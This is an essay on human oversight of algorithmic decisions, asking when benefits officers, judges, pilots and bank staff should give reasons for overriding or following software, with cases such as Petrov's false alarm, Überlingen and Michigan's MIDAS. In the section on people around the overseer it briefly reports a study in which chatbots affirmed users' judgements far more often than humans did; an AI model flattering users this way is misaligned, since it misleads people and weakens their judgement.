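Legal writers often defend reason-giving as a form of respect. A benefits officer and a claimant are equals as citizens, so the officer can't expect the claimant to accept a refusal just because he wants it. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, who wrote that public decisions without reasons are "akin to orders". Kochan (2026) finds the same idea in the American Declaration of Independence, whose signers treated stating their reasons as a duty and not just a way to win support.

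Yet many people use power without explaining themselves, including voters, who cast secret ballots, and jurors, whose verdicts can send someone to prison. Deeks describes a pattern in which Congress, whose authority comes from elections, passes laws without giving reasons, while unelected federal judges write long opinions. The benefits officer is also unelected and, unlike a juror, decides thousands of cases alone.

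The fact that Kentucky's judges are elected is a weak reason to require less justification from them. The legal scholar Glen Staszewski argues that elections can hold officials to account for a particular decision only if voters know about it, know who made it and vote on that basis. Hardly any voters know about a bail decision made over the telephone.

The case for requiring an explanation is weaker for private companies. A customer who picks one of two plumbers owes the other no explanation. But an employer that screens thousands of applicants has more power over them than the customer has over the plumber, especially if its competitors use the same software, because the people it rejects may have few other places to apply.

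### Could a good record replace reasons?

Some philosophers think that results matter more than explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) traces their view to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it produces the right result often enough. A fair criminal trial, for example, usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that doctors may rely on a system nobody can explain if it is reliable, because insisting on a less accurate one would leave some patients undiagnosed.

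The same argument could excuse an overseer who gives no reasons. If a radiologist dismisses the software's warnings and is nearly always right, her hospital may not care why she dismisses them.

Buijsman replies that good results depend partly on people being able to correct mistakes. A claimant may accept every fact in her file and still think the officer drew the wrong conclusion. She can't argue with his reasoning unless she knows what it was. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, even allowing for this benefit of correction, the argument from results favours using it.

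Good records are also scarce, as the difficulty of telling good bail judges from bad ones showed. An employer could use a reliable record to judge whether an overseer is good at the job, but a claimant couldn't learn from it why the overseer refused her claim.

### What silence can hide

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons", a 1995 article, that a duty to give reasons makes sense where institutions have grounds to expect bias, self-interest, haste or too little thought. Having to write reasons down slows a hasty official and makes some decisions harder to defend. An officer who refuses people from one street because he dislikes foreigners can't give that as his reason. He can give a different one, so the duty works best against decisions that have no respectable excuse.

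But none of this applies only to overrides, since an overseer who agrees with an algorithm without giving reasons can hide just as much. The three premises therefore support a duty to explain decisions, whether or not they depart from an algorithm.

A duty to explain the departure itself needs a further argument, which can be drawn from administrative law. American agencies that make rules must address evidence against their conclusions, as Deeks notes. If a fraud score is evidence, an officer who pays despite a high score should explain how he weighed it, and an officer who refuses because of the score should explain how he weighed the claimant's new lease. The officer has to say more about stronger evidence, and a few words at most about a score that is wrong half the time.

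### Equal treatment, appeal and learning

Reasons also help ensure that officials treat similar people alike. Schauer (2009) observes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. For example, a doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, though something else about them may outweigh that reason.

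Giving a reason is therefore like making a promise. Suppose the benefits officer pays a claimant with a high score and gives as his reason that she has just moved and he has seen the new lease. When another claimant brings him a new lease, he must pay her too or explain the difference. He would not have made that commitment if he had paid the first claimant without giving a reason.

Giving a reason can be awkward because it commits the decision-maker in later cases. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own action when a court enforces it. Taken literally, that reasoning also covered a great many wills, contracts and trespass cases, but the Court proved unwilling to apply it to them. Schauer concludes that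 judges who say little may simply be wary of binding themselves in cases they can't foresee. An officer who ignores an algorithm has the same motive to write something vague, such as "exceptional circumstances", instead of a specific reason, such as "recent move, lease seen".

It is also unclear how strongly such commitments bind people in practice. Stack's *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test* reviews experiments by the legal scholar Jed Stiglitz in which people who had to give reasons made decisions closer to what the law required, particularly when they knew that someone would review the reasons. But Stiglitz did not test whether giving a reason once constrained people's later decisions. In an office, one officer's reasons also can't guide his colleagues unless somebody collects them.

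If officers record why they override the software and somebody reads their notes, the department can learn from them. For example, if forty notes mention a recent move, the model may be treating a change of address as a sign of fraud, which the developers can investigate. Without the notes, the department would know only that its officers had disagreed with the software forty times.

Reasons help with appeals in a similar way, by giving the reviewer something definite to test. But they can also make an appeal less likely when it is most needed. Stiglitz found that reasons improved the public's opinion of a decision most when the decision looked dubious. Stack finds the experiments somewhat reassuring, but a claimant with a good case might drop it after reading a fluent explanation of a bad refusal.

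### When experts can't say how they know

A hotline worker may sense that a caller is lying but be unable to explain why she thinks so. If she must justify every override, she might act only on what she can put into words. Deeks cites an experiment by John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) in which people who had to give reasons did better at analytical tasks but worse at intuitive ones.

This objection is stronger when the expert has had a chance to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and people find out whether they were right. A nurse who sees within hours whether a patient gets worse may well have reliable hunches. A bail judge has less chance to develop them, because he never finds out whether the people he detains would have fled or committed crimes if released.

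An overseer could also be required to give less than a full explanation. The hotline worker might write "caller sounded coached", and a colleague could listen to the recording. If she has nothing that specific, she could be allowed to write "hunch", and the county could later check how her hunches turned out. That would be more useful than an invented reason, as long as managers don't punish people for using the word.

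### Reasons written for show

Judges, like the shoppers who praised identical stockings, may sincerely give reasons that were not their real ones. According to Schauer, the conventional view among lawyers is that judicial opinions make choices look as if earlier cases had compelled them, and many judges probably sense the right outcome before they look for legal support.

Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't find a public justification for the result they had in mind. Failing to find one teaches them something about the result, even though the opinion would not have been a faithful record of their thoughts. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) argues that judges owe sincere public justifications, which he distinguishes from full candour. On this view, an overseer must believe that the reasons he gives justify the decision, but he need not describe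 everything he thought.

Requiring overseers to give reasons is more useful for checking whether the evidence supports a decision than for finding bias. An officer who distrusts a claimant because of her accent may honestly believe that he refused her over a missing payslip. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to look at how he treated other people with missing payslips. The auditor can at least use his stated reason to choose which cases to compare.

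Software that writes the reasons makes this problem worse. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses whether generative AI should make it so easy for benefits referees in Nevada to produce justifications. Little is lost when the software only tidies the wording of a decision the referee reached herself. But if it supplies the reasons and she skims them, nobody has tested the decision by trying to justify it, and she will hardly feel bound by those reasons. Well-written reasons on file would then be poor evidence that anyone had thought about the case.

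### The cost of disagreeing

Having to explain overrides can deter people from making them, including some they ought to make. The obvious remedy is to require reasons for following the output too. The earlier model of the benefits officer shows how far this helps. Here *w* is the probability, in his view, that following the score would be a mistake, *a* is what wrongly following it costs him (a wrongful override costs 1), and *k* is the cost of writing a reason for an override. If a reason for following the score costs him *k′*, he overrides when

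*w* > (1 + *k* − *k′*) / (1 + *a*)

If explaining an override takes as much effort as explaining a decision to follow the score, *k* and *k′* cancel out and the overseer decides as if he had to explain neither. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, having to explain only overrides made him wait until he was 55% sure that the score was wrong. Having to explain either decision, with equal effort, lowers this threshold to 50%.

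But if he can explain agreement by typing "consistent with score", *k′* might be only 0.02, and he still waits until he is 54% sure before overriding the score. Requiring reasons for both choices then takes more of the office's time and removes almost none of the bias towards agreement. It also doesn't change how people assign blame, so he still leans towards the score if they would blame him less for wrongly following it than for wrongly overriding it.

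### Why should the algorithm be the default?

A rule that requires officers to explain a decision only when they override the algorithm treats the algorithm's output as the default. It is fair to ask why the output should have that status. A claimant's file also contains other evidence, such as bank statements and a landlord's letter, and nobody proposes that officers fill in a special form when they disagree with what the landlord wrote.

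Sometimes there is a good reason to require an overseer to justify ignoring an algorithm. The output may carry out a policy that a legislature was entitled to choose, as Kentucky's release recommendations did. It may have proved more accurate than the people overriding it at answering the question the law tells them to answer. Or many people may need to act on the same instruction at once, so that departing from it is dangerous even when it looks sensible. If none of these applies, the score is one more piece of evidence, and buying the software does not give it any greater authority.

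"Why did you make this decision?" is a better question for the form than "Why was the score wrong?", which would push an officer towards a false answer if he accepted the prediction but made the payment for some other reason. The better question also works when the officer agrees with the algorithm.

### Grounds for staying silent

Even courts, which write more reasons than almost anyone, leave most of their decisions unexplained. In the term that began in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It normally turns down the rest in a single line. Trial judges routinely answer objections with just "sustained" or "overruled", and Schauer points out that trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain each ruling.

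Cohen (2015), in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, argues that giving reasons is often in tension with guidance, sincerity and efficiency, and that judges have to balance them. For example, three judges who agree on a result for different reasons can publish one clear compromise that none of them fully believes, or three sincere opinions that give lawyers no clear guidance. Platt (2016), in *Deciding Not to Decide*, offers a limited defence of judges who concur without giving reasons, as Justice Samuel Alito once did in a single sentence.

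These examples support an overseer's silence less than they appear to. A judge who concurs without comment is usually one of several, and a colleague's opinion explains the result. When the Supreme Court declines a case, the lower court's decision stands, and that court has often given reasons. Trial rulings are small steps towards a judgment that someone can appeal. But when an officer acting alone makes a final decision to refuse a claimant, nobody else explains the refusal and the claimant cannot appeal it. The comparison works better for a caseworker choosing which file to open next, provided that a later decision about the person comes with reasons.

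Cohen also raised a more basic doubt, concluding from a study of French immigration cases that reasons can seldom guarantee any particular value claimed for them. How far reasons empower the people who receive them depends on how decision-makers see the task of writing them. A refusal letter made up of standard paragraphs, for example, does little for its recipient. This is a strong argument against expecting much from a duty to give reasons by itself, but it does little to justify silence, which empowers the recipient even less.

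Secrecy is a separate argument against requiring reasons, since a department may not want fraudsters to learn which documents convinced its staff. Deeks shows that officials can give reasons to a closed audience, and argues that this is better than giving none, though worse than giving them publicly. If a judge on the US court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance refuses an application, she must write down each of her reasons, which a higher court can review in secret. An officer could likewise record his full reasons for an auditor and send the claimant a shorter version.

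### Petrov's logbook

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov is the standard example of a man who trusted his instincts over a machine, but he also had reasons he could put into words. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would send far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut, and by his own account he was far from certain.

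His superiors reportedly praised him at first and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. He said he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He also believed the army could not reward him without embarrassing the people who had built the system.

It would have been absurd to demand written reasons from Stanislav Petrov during the missile alert, and punishing him for the gap in the log would have taught the next officer to pass the warning up the chain of command. But his superiors had good grounds to want his reasons, because they needed to know why the satellites had failed and whether other officers would have reacted the same way. He could have said "only five missiles" on the telephone in two seconds, and someone could have interviewed him properly the next morning. Instead, the public knows his reasoning mainly from interviews he gave years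 later, after he had told the story many times.

It also matters that he was right. If the missiles had been real, his superiors would have wanted to know whether he had a sound basis for dismissing the warning, and an empty log would have looked much worse.

### The emergency stop

A worker who sees a sleeve caught in a machine should press the red button at once. International standards for machinery require a single human action to be enough, so even one question on a screen would be a step too many. The worker doesn't need to be sure, because stopping a production line unnecessarily for a few minutes is much less serious than a colleague possibly losing an arm.

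An overseer who stops an algorithm should explain why before it restarts. At Toyota's factories, workers who notice a problem pull a cord or press a button, and a team leader comes to find out what is wrong. They discuss the fault, so the worker has little reason to fear the conversation.

Some stops can do harm. A passenger who halts a train in a tunnel during a fire may put everyone on board in more danger. The stop button should still work immediately, but the more harm a stop can do to other people, the more the people affected can fairly expect an explanation afterwards.

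### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a device that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a cargo Boeing were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their device told them to climb, while the Boeing's device told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

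The two devices had coordinated their instructions so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend, which works only if neither crew does the opposite. The Tupolev's crew overrode the algorithm on a human expert's advice, which sounds reasonable but defeated this coordination. German investigators found that the rules on what pilots should do when the device and the controller disagreed were incomplete and partly contradictory.

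The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, tightened the procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow the device immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. If this takes them off the course the controller had cleared, they report the departure afterwards, as soon as their workload allows.

Collision-avoidance instructions in aircraft are about the best case for treating a machine's output as the default. Pilots have no time to deliberate, ignoring an instruction can wreck the other crew's manoeuvre, and a crew has much less information about the other aircraft than the two devices have together. If a duty to explain discourages pilots from ignoring the device, that is a benefit. Even so, EU rules require crews to report every such instruction within 72 hours, whether or not they followed it, because investigators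 can also learn from the ones that worked.

### Releasing someone scored high risk

Suppose a defendant gets the highest possible score, mostly because he missed several court dates. The judge learns that he was in hospital on those days and releases him despite the score. The defendant has nothing to complain about, but the prosecutor, and perhaps a frightened victim, may want to know why he is free. If the judge tells them he was in hospital, they can check that.

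A defendant whom a judge detains in line with a high score has a much stronger claim to an explanation than a prosecutor has when a judge releases such a defendant, since the detained defendant is in jail without a conviction. If judges had to explain only their overrides, the prosecutor would get reasons for the release, but the detained defendant would get none. New Jersey avoids this by requiring written reasons for every detention order as well as for overrides. The strongest claim belongs to a defendant whom a judge detains despite a low score, because he has lost his liberty and the judge has rejected evidence in his favour.

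The duty to give reasons should therefore depend mainly on how a decision affects someone, and only secondarily on whether it matches the algorithm's output. In benefits cases, too, a claimant needs reasons if an officer refuses her claim, whatever her score was. A claimant who is paid has little use for reasons, but the public may want an auditor to see some because it funds the payment.

### Four possible rules

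| Rule | What a reviewer gets | Main drawback | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The decision alone | Nobody can tell judgement from whim | Small or provisional choices, and votes that someone else explains |
| Reasons for overrides only | The grounds for each departure | Agreement is easier and stays unexplained | Outputs with a strong claim to be the default, as in collision avoidance |
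| Reasons for both choices | The stated grounds for every decision | Time, and a temptation to use stock phrases | Serious decisions about a person, such as detention |
| Reasons on request or afterwards | The grounds in cases that someone picks | Memories fade, and someone has to ask | Emergencies, and routine work with random checks |

If an office handles 1,000 requests, officers override 100 scores and each explanation takes three minutes, explaining only the overrides takes five hours and explaining every decision takes fifty. A manager who asks for reasons in a random 5% of cases uses two and a half hours of the officers' time and learns why they agreed with scores as well as why they overrode them. But she will miss most of the bad decisions, so random checks are more useful to an office that wants to know how its staff work than to a claimant who wants to know why she got nothing.

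An office can also require reasons only for decisions that go against the person affected. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the others to an employee, who assesses them without any AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the employee who examined it, and nobody spends time justifying payments the customer wanted. The insurer also checks the automatic payments regularly, because customers are unlikely to complain about money they should not have received.

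Requiring overseers to give reasons on request works only if the person affected knows there is something to ask about, and a benefits claimant often won't. Someone else must therefore also be able to ask, soon after the decision. American aviation rules let the regulator demand a written report from any pilot who broke a rule in an emergency, and the pilot is likely to remember the emergency. But a benefits officer may forget a routine case within days, so a manager who wants the officer's reasons should ask the same day.

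## What does accountability require beyond the power to intervene?

An overseer can honestly account for a decision only if he was in a position to make it. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of people who did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found errors in 93% of the accusations the system made by itself and 44% of those a person had reviewed.

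The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, since they may have had different kinds of cases. They had the power to stop a false accusation, but nearly half of the accusations they reviewed were still false. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. These figures suggest that this would reduce false accusations but still leave many.

It is fair to hold overseers to account only if they have information that does not come from the algorithm, the competence to use it, enough time, and authority they can exercise without suffering for it. Accountability also requires a record of what they did, someone else to read it, and consequences for the organisation if the record is bad.

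### Deciding what the person is for

Lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering phrase, "men are better at, machines are better at". A legislator sees that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and adds a human to handle them, assuming that the strengths of the two will add up. But this may create a job that people do poorly, such as watching for rare faults.

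Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop. The person may correct errors, step in when the system breaks down, explain decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, slow the process down, or help others use the software. Or the person may be there mainly as a sign that something has been done, or to preserve a job.

Human overseers need different powers depending on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains the result must understand how the system reached it but does not need the power to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame, whom the legal literature calls a "liability sponge", needs only to be present. An office can therefore announce that its staff correct errors without giving them the power to change results or any insight into how the system reached them.

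Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state the human's intended role or make deployers state it. Deployers who defend their description well would face lighter scrutiny, and those who refuse to give one would face penalties. They doubt that many designers will admit to wanting a human there to absorb liability. Even a flattering description would be useful, because a court or an auditor could test it. If the department says its officers are there to catch wrong scores, the court or auditor can ask how many they catch.

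Some jobs combine two roles that can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the hiring software. If she can correct it only by inviting people whose applications look weaker, she has to fail in one of the two roles.

### Information that does not come from the algorithm

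Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to see what needs doing. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which people lose when they are exhausted or when the work is too dull for anyone to stay alert. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who reverses the high rankings of Black applicants to a university may have the first three, but his oversight is still ineffective.

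In their account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, and the fourth, having the right intentions, makes a responsible overseer effective. These conditions are a good test of whether blame would be fair, but they don't test accountability in Bovens's sense, because an overseer could meet all four and never have to explain himself to anyone.

Epistemic access depends heavily on where the overseer's information comes from. Suppose a fraud model flags a claimant because a government database has her old address. If the officer's screen takes her address from the same database, he will compare it with her application, see a mismatch and agree with the score. He has checked the file, but his agreement adds no evidence because it relies on the same database error, and a court that treated it as a second opinion would count that error twice.

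To check the data behind the score, the overseer would need another source, such as the tenant's lease or a call to her landlord. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had sources like these, which is probably why they caught so many faulty scores. Sterz and colleagues also mention withholding the output until overseers have formed a view. This keeps the score from influencing their first impression, but an impression based on the same bad data will still be wrong.

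### Competence

An overseer with good information may still not know how to interpret it. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and early accounts blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system called MCAS. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about MCAS, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately. When pilots later faced MCAS emergencies in a simulator, they used the wrong procedures.

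A pilot who has never learned that a system exists cannot explain how she dealt with it, so the explanation should come from whoever decided what to put in the training.

Competence can also fade after training. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research on AI systems that give people direct answers instead of helping them think. People relied on these systems more over time and then missed more errors, including obvious ones. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, which a certificate from an officer's first week would not show.

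### Time

Suppose an officer has to close 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If reading each file takes five minutes, he has 250 minutes left, enough for twelve 20-minute checks. If 20 files need such a check, he has to close eight without one, however conscientious he is.

It would be unfair to ask him why he did not check those eight. The manager who set the target made that decision, probably without thinking of it as one. Spatola argues that in offices like this, relying on the software becomes rational, because for an employee the drawbacks of questioning it outweigh the apparent benefits. In extreme cases, a shortage of time removes the power to intervene altogether, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of an override option that is available for only a split second.

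Deployers can save time by sending people fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues describe software that proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, the person and software together make more accurate decisions this way. But the person never sees the cases in which the software's single answer was wrong, so someone else has to look for those.

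Giving overseers too little work can be as bad as giving them too much. American rail regulations, which draw on research on how people work with machines, require designers of some train-control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops, reports that people are more likely to want to oversee a system well if they find the job satisfying and their contribution meaningful. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

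### Authority without reprisal

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Crick adds that a reviewer needs permission as well as practical power. A working override is of little use if reviewers know that their manager dislikes overrides.

A reprisal can be as mild as a meeting. If every override leads to one and agreeing with the algorithm never does, the officer will learn to agree. Sterz and colleagues warn that a compulsory report can have the same effect.

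A manager can help officers feel safer overriding the algorithm by reviewing decisions that follow it as often as decisions that override it, and by judging each override on what the officer could have known at the time. She shouldn't promise immunity, because an officer who overrides the algorithm to pay a relative ought to worry about the review.

### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that it is a mistake to picture the overseer as a person working alone, even though these conditions could all describe one. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who treat expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law as something people produce through their interactions. If that is right, an overseer's ability to spot a bad output depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by the decision.

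Banks worries that AI will weaken the first of these. An officer unsure about a file might once have asked a colleague, but a precise-looking score can make asking seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the chatbots that affirmed them. Someone who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to tolerate.

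The study concerned chatbots, and a fraud score does not flatter its user, so the study does not show that scores isolate officials. That part of the theory still needs testing, but the part about developers has more support. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment corrected a failing AI case by case and mostly told no one, so a developer would have learned little from them. An officer who notices that the model rates people who have just moved as higher risk needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs to be able to change the model. Banks also wants developers to study how professionals work together, because interviewing a few experts would miss much of it.

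The claimant can also help the overseer, because she has information the algorithm lacks, in documents such as her lease. If the office lets her send these before the decision, he can use that information, and she gets some idea of what he is deciding.

Close relationships can also hinder accountability. Colleagues who advise each other every day may be reluctant to report each other, and a decision that four people discussed is harder to attribute to any one of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that effective oversight may have to be spread over several people, layers of management and organisations. Each of them then needs a defined role, or responsibility will again be hard to assign, which is known as the problem of many hands.

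### How banks record overrides

Rules already require European banks to trace overrides to the people responsible and to the results. A bank must hold capital in proportion to the risk of its loans. Some banks estimate that risk with their own models, which sort borrowers into grades, each with a probability of default. Employees can override a borrower's grade.

Article 172(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires the bank to document in advance when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs and who may approve an override. The bank must also record each override and the people responsible, and analyse how loans performed after an override, with a separate assessment for each person who overrode ratings.

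Suppose the model gives a bakery a grade with a 2% chance of default within a year. A credit officer knows that the bakery has just lost its biggest customer and moves it to a grade with a 4% chance. The bakery's outcome alone can't show whether the officer was right, because it will probably survive either way. But after several hundred such changes, the bank can check whether the loans its staff moved down defaulted about twice as often as those they left in the original grade. If they did, the staff were using relevant information that was missing from the model.

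The rules also cover overrides that are easy to miss. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), name three places where judgement can enter: the model's qualitative variables, its other inputs and its final output. Virginia's pretrial officers could change a defendant's score by deciding what counted as a job. Had they worked in a bank, they would have had to record that judgement. The guidelines also ask banks to record the rationale for each override and to limit overrides that make a borrower look safer, since these let the bank hold less capital. They also say that a bank must take overrides into account when it calibrates its default estimates, and should analyse how a change of policy affects the number and scope of overrides.

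The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) sets out how supervisors must check that banks comply with the rules on internal ratings. Large banks in the euro area need permission from the European Central Bank to use their own models (ECB, 2026). A bank that loses this permission has to use standard formulas, which usually means holding more capital. Because the bank bears this consequence, it has a reason to make its staff keep proper records.

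Unlike most deployers, a bank can find out whether a borrower such as a bakery defaults, because the borrower usually has its loan whichever grade it gets. But when a bank refuses a loan or an officer refuses a claim, the applicant or claimant never gets the chance to show that the refusal was wrong.

Even in banks, the analysis of each person's overrides can be weak. An officer who overrides 50 ratings a year for borrowers with a 2% chance of default would see no defaults in about 36% of years. If she is a poor judge and the true chance is 4%, she would still see none in about 13% of years. Her manager may need many years of data to assess her judgment, and by then she may have left.

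The rules also exist to keep banks solvent, and banks account for overrides to their supervisor. Article 172 does not entitle a baker to an explanation if her loan costs more because an officer took a pessimistic view of her business. Supervisors have less reason to worry about overrides that are too harsh than about those that are too lenient, so a benefits office would need to change this model before adopting it.

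### What to write down

A benefits office could keep a similar record without much typing, because software can fill in most of it.

| Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The output exactly as the officer saw it, and the model's version | Separate the officer's mistakes from a software fault |
| The documents he opened, and when | See whether he had any information beyond the score |
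| His decision, his name and who approved it | Compare officers, and know whom to ask |
| A short reason, written before the result is known | Check it against the file |
| The later result, including any appeal | Find out which overrides were right |

Offices are most likely to lack the last entry, because the decision is recorded in one system and the appeal or fraud investigation in another. Linking the two systems is tedious technical work that requires funding.

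Suppose two benefits officers each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 100. The first is right in 70 of these overrides and the second in 30. Compared with following every recommendation, the first has made 40 fewer wrong decisions and the second 40 more. Their override rates are the same, so a reviewer can distinguish them only with records that link their decisions to the results.

With results for all 200 overrides, so large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If there were only ten results for each officer, one who is right 30% of the time would look at least as good as one who is right 70% of the time in about one comparison in twenty. Smaller differences are harder to detect. If the officers' true rates were 55% and 45%, the weaker one would look at least as good in about 9% of comparisons, even with 100 results each. The office should also allocate files at random, because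 otherwise the second officer could reasonably say that his cases were harder.

### Auditing agreement

The two officers also accepted a total of 1,800 recommendations, which an analysis of overrides leaves out. Suppose 2% of these, or 36, are wrong. If the manager picks 200 of the 1,800 at random and has someone decide those cases again, she should expect to find about four errors.

An audit that finds four errors in 200 files gives only a rough estimate of the true error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If the rate doubled from 2% to 4% the following year, the same audit would still find four or fewer errors about one time in ten. An audit of this size is better at ruling out very high error rates. If a fifth of the accepted outputs were wrong, the auditor would find around 40 errors.

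The auditor should make up her own mind before seeing the score or the officer's decision, since she is as prone to automation bias as he is. She also makes mistakes. If she wrongly objects to 1% of the correct decisions, she will make about two mistaken objections alongside the four valid ones, and a third of the officers she criticises will have done nothing wrong. A second auditor should therefore review every file where the first disagreed with the officer, and some where she agreed.

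At 15 minutes a file, the audit takes 50 hours, or more than twelve hours for each error found. The manager could find more errors in the same time by choosing suspicious files, such as those the officer closed in under a minute. But she could not then estimate how common errors are in the rest, so a sensible office would do some of each kind of audit.

About 32 of the 36 errors remain in files that the auditor did not open. Those claimants still need a letter that tells them enough to appeal. Their complaints can also alert the office to errors that its sample missed.

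### When nobody learns the result

The comparison between the two officers assumed that the manager knew which overrides were right, but she would usually know this for only some of them. Suppose 60 of each officer's 100 overrides were payments made despite a high score, and the office later learned whether each claimant had been honest. The other 40 were refusals despite a low score, and no one knows what those claimants would have done with the money.

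Suppose the first officer was right in 45 of his 60 payments and the second in 20 of his 60. The first officer was then right between 45 and 85 times overall, depending on how many of his 40 refusals were correct. The second officer, who also made 40 refusals, was right between 20 and 60 times. Because these ranges overlap, the manager can't be certain that the first officer is better, though she could reasonably suspect it. She knows least about the refusals, which are the overrides that harm claimants most if they are wrong.

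An office can partly narrow the gap in several ways. An experienced colleague can decide the refused cases again, which shows how often experts agree but not whether they are right. If the office allocates cases at random, researchers can compare strict officers with lenient ones, as they did with bail judges, but the comparison needs thousands of cases. Appeals reveal errors, but only in the cases of people who had the energy and knowledge to appeal.

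The most informative method is to approve a small random share of the cases that officers would refuse and see what happens. For a small advance on a benefit, this costs the department a little money and harms no claimant. But it would be indefensible to leave a child in a dangerous home to get better data.

The results of some decisions cannot show whether they were right. If an officer pays a claimant because she has no food in the house, learning later that her claim was honest does not show whether he gave hardship the right weight. A reviewer has to judge his reasons directly. Results can also mislead in single cases, since an officer who accepts an excellent forgery may have done everything anyone could ask of him.

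### Somebody has to read it

The two hospitals in Riyadh recorded thousands of overrides a day, with reasons, but the reasons stayed meaningless for years. When no one reads the reasons, staff soon enter whatever is quickest. Whoever reviews the records also needs the right to demand the underlying file, enough knowledge to understand it, and some independence from the people who chose the software, because a manager who recommended buying the software is a poor judge of whether her staff should override it more.

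Even a careful investigation can overlook the people who chose the system. On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *USS John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain used the ship's new navigation system in manual mode because it had proved prone to errors. He did not know that manual mode switched off safeguards and let sailors transfer control of the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that the helmsmen missed it.

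The Navy charged the captain with homicide, although he eventually pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. He had done what overseers are supposed to do when they distrust a system, but he lacked the information he needed to do it safely. A forum examined the record, but the known consequences fell on people in the ship's crew and chain of command. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers.

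### Making the organisation justify the algorithm

A more radical response is to question the organisation before it uses the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green thinks nearly all of them assume, against the evidence, that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

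His main argument is that this assumption makes bad algorithms easier to adopt. When people object that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, the agency answers that an official will check every result. If officials check badly, the tool is as dangerous as its critics said, but the objection no longer persuades people. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers got, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion".

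Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the investigators, because they had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

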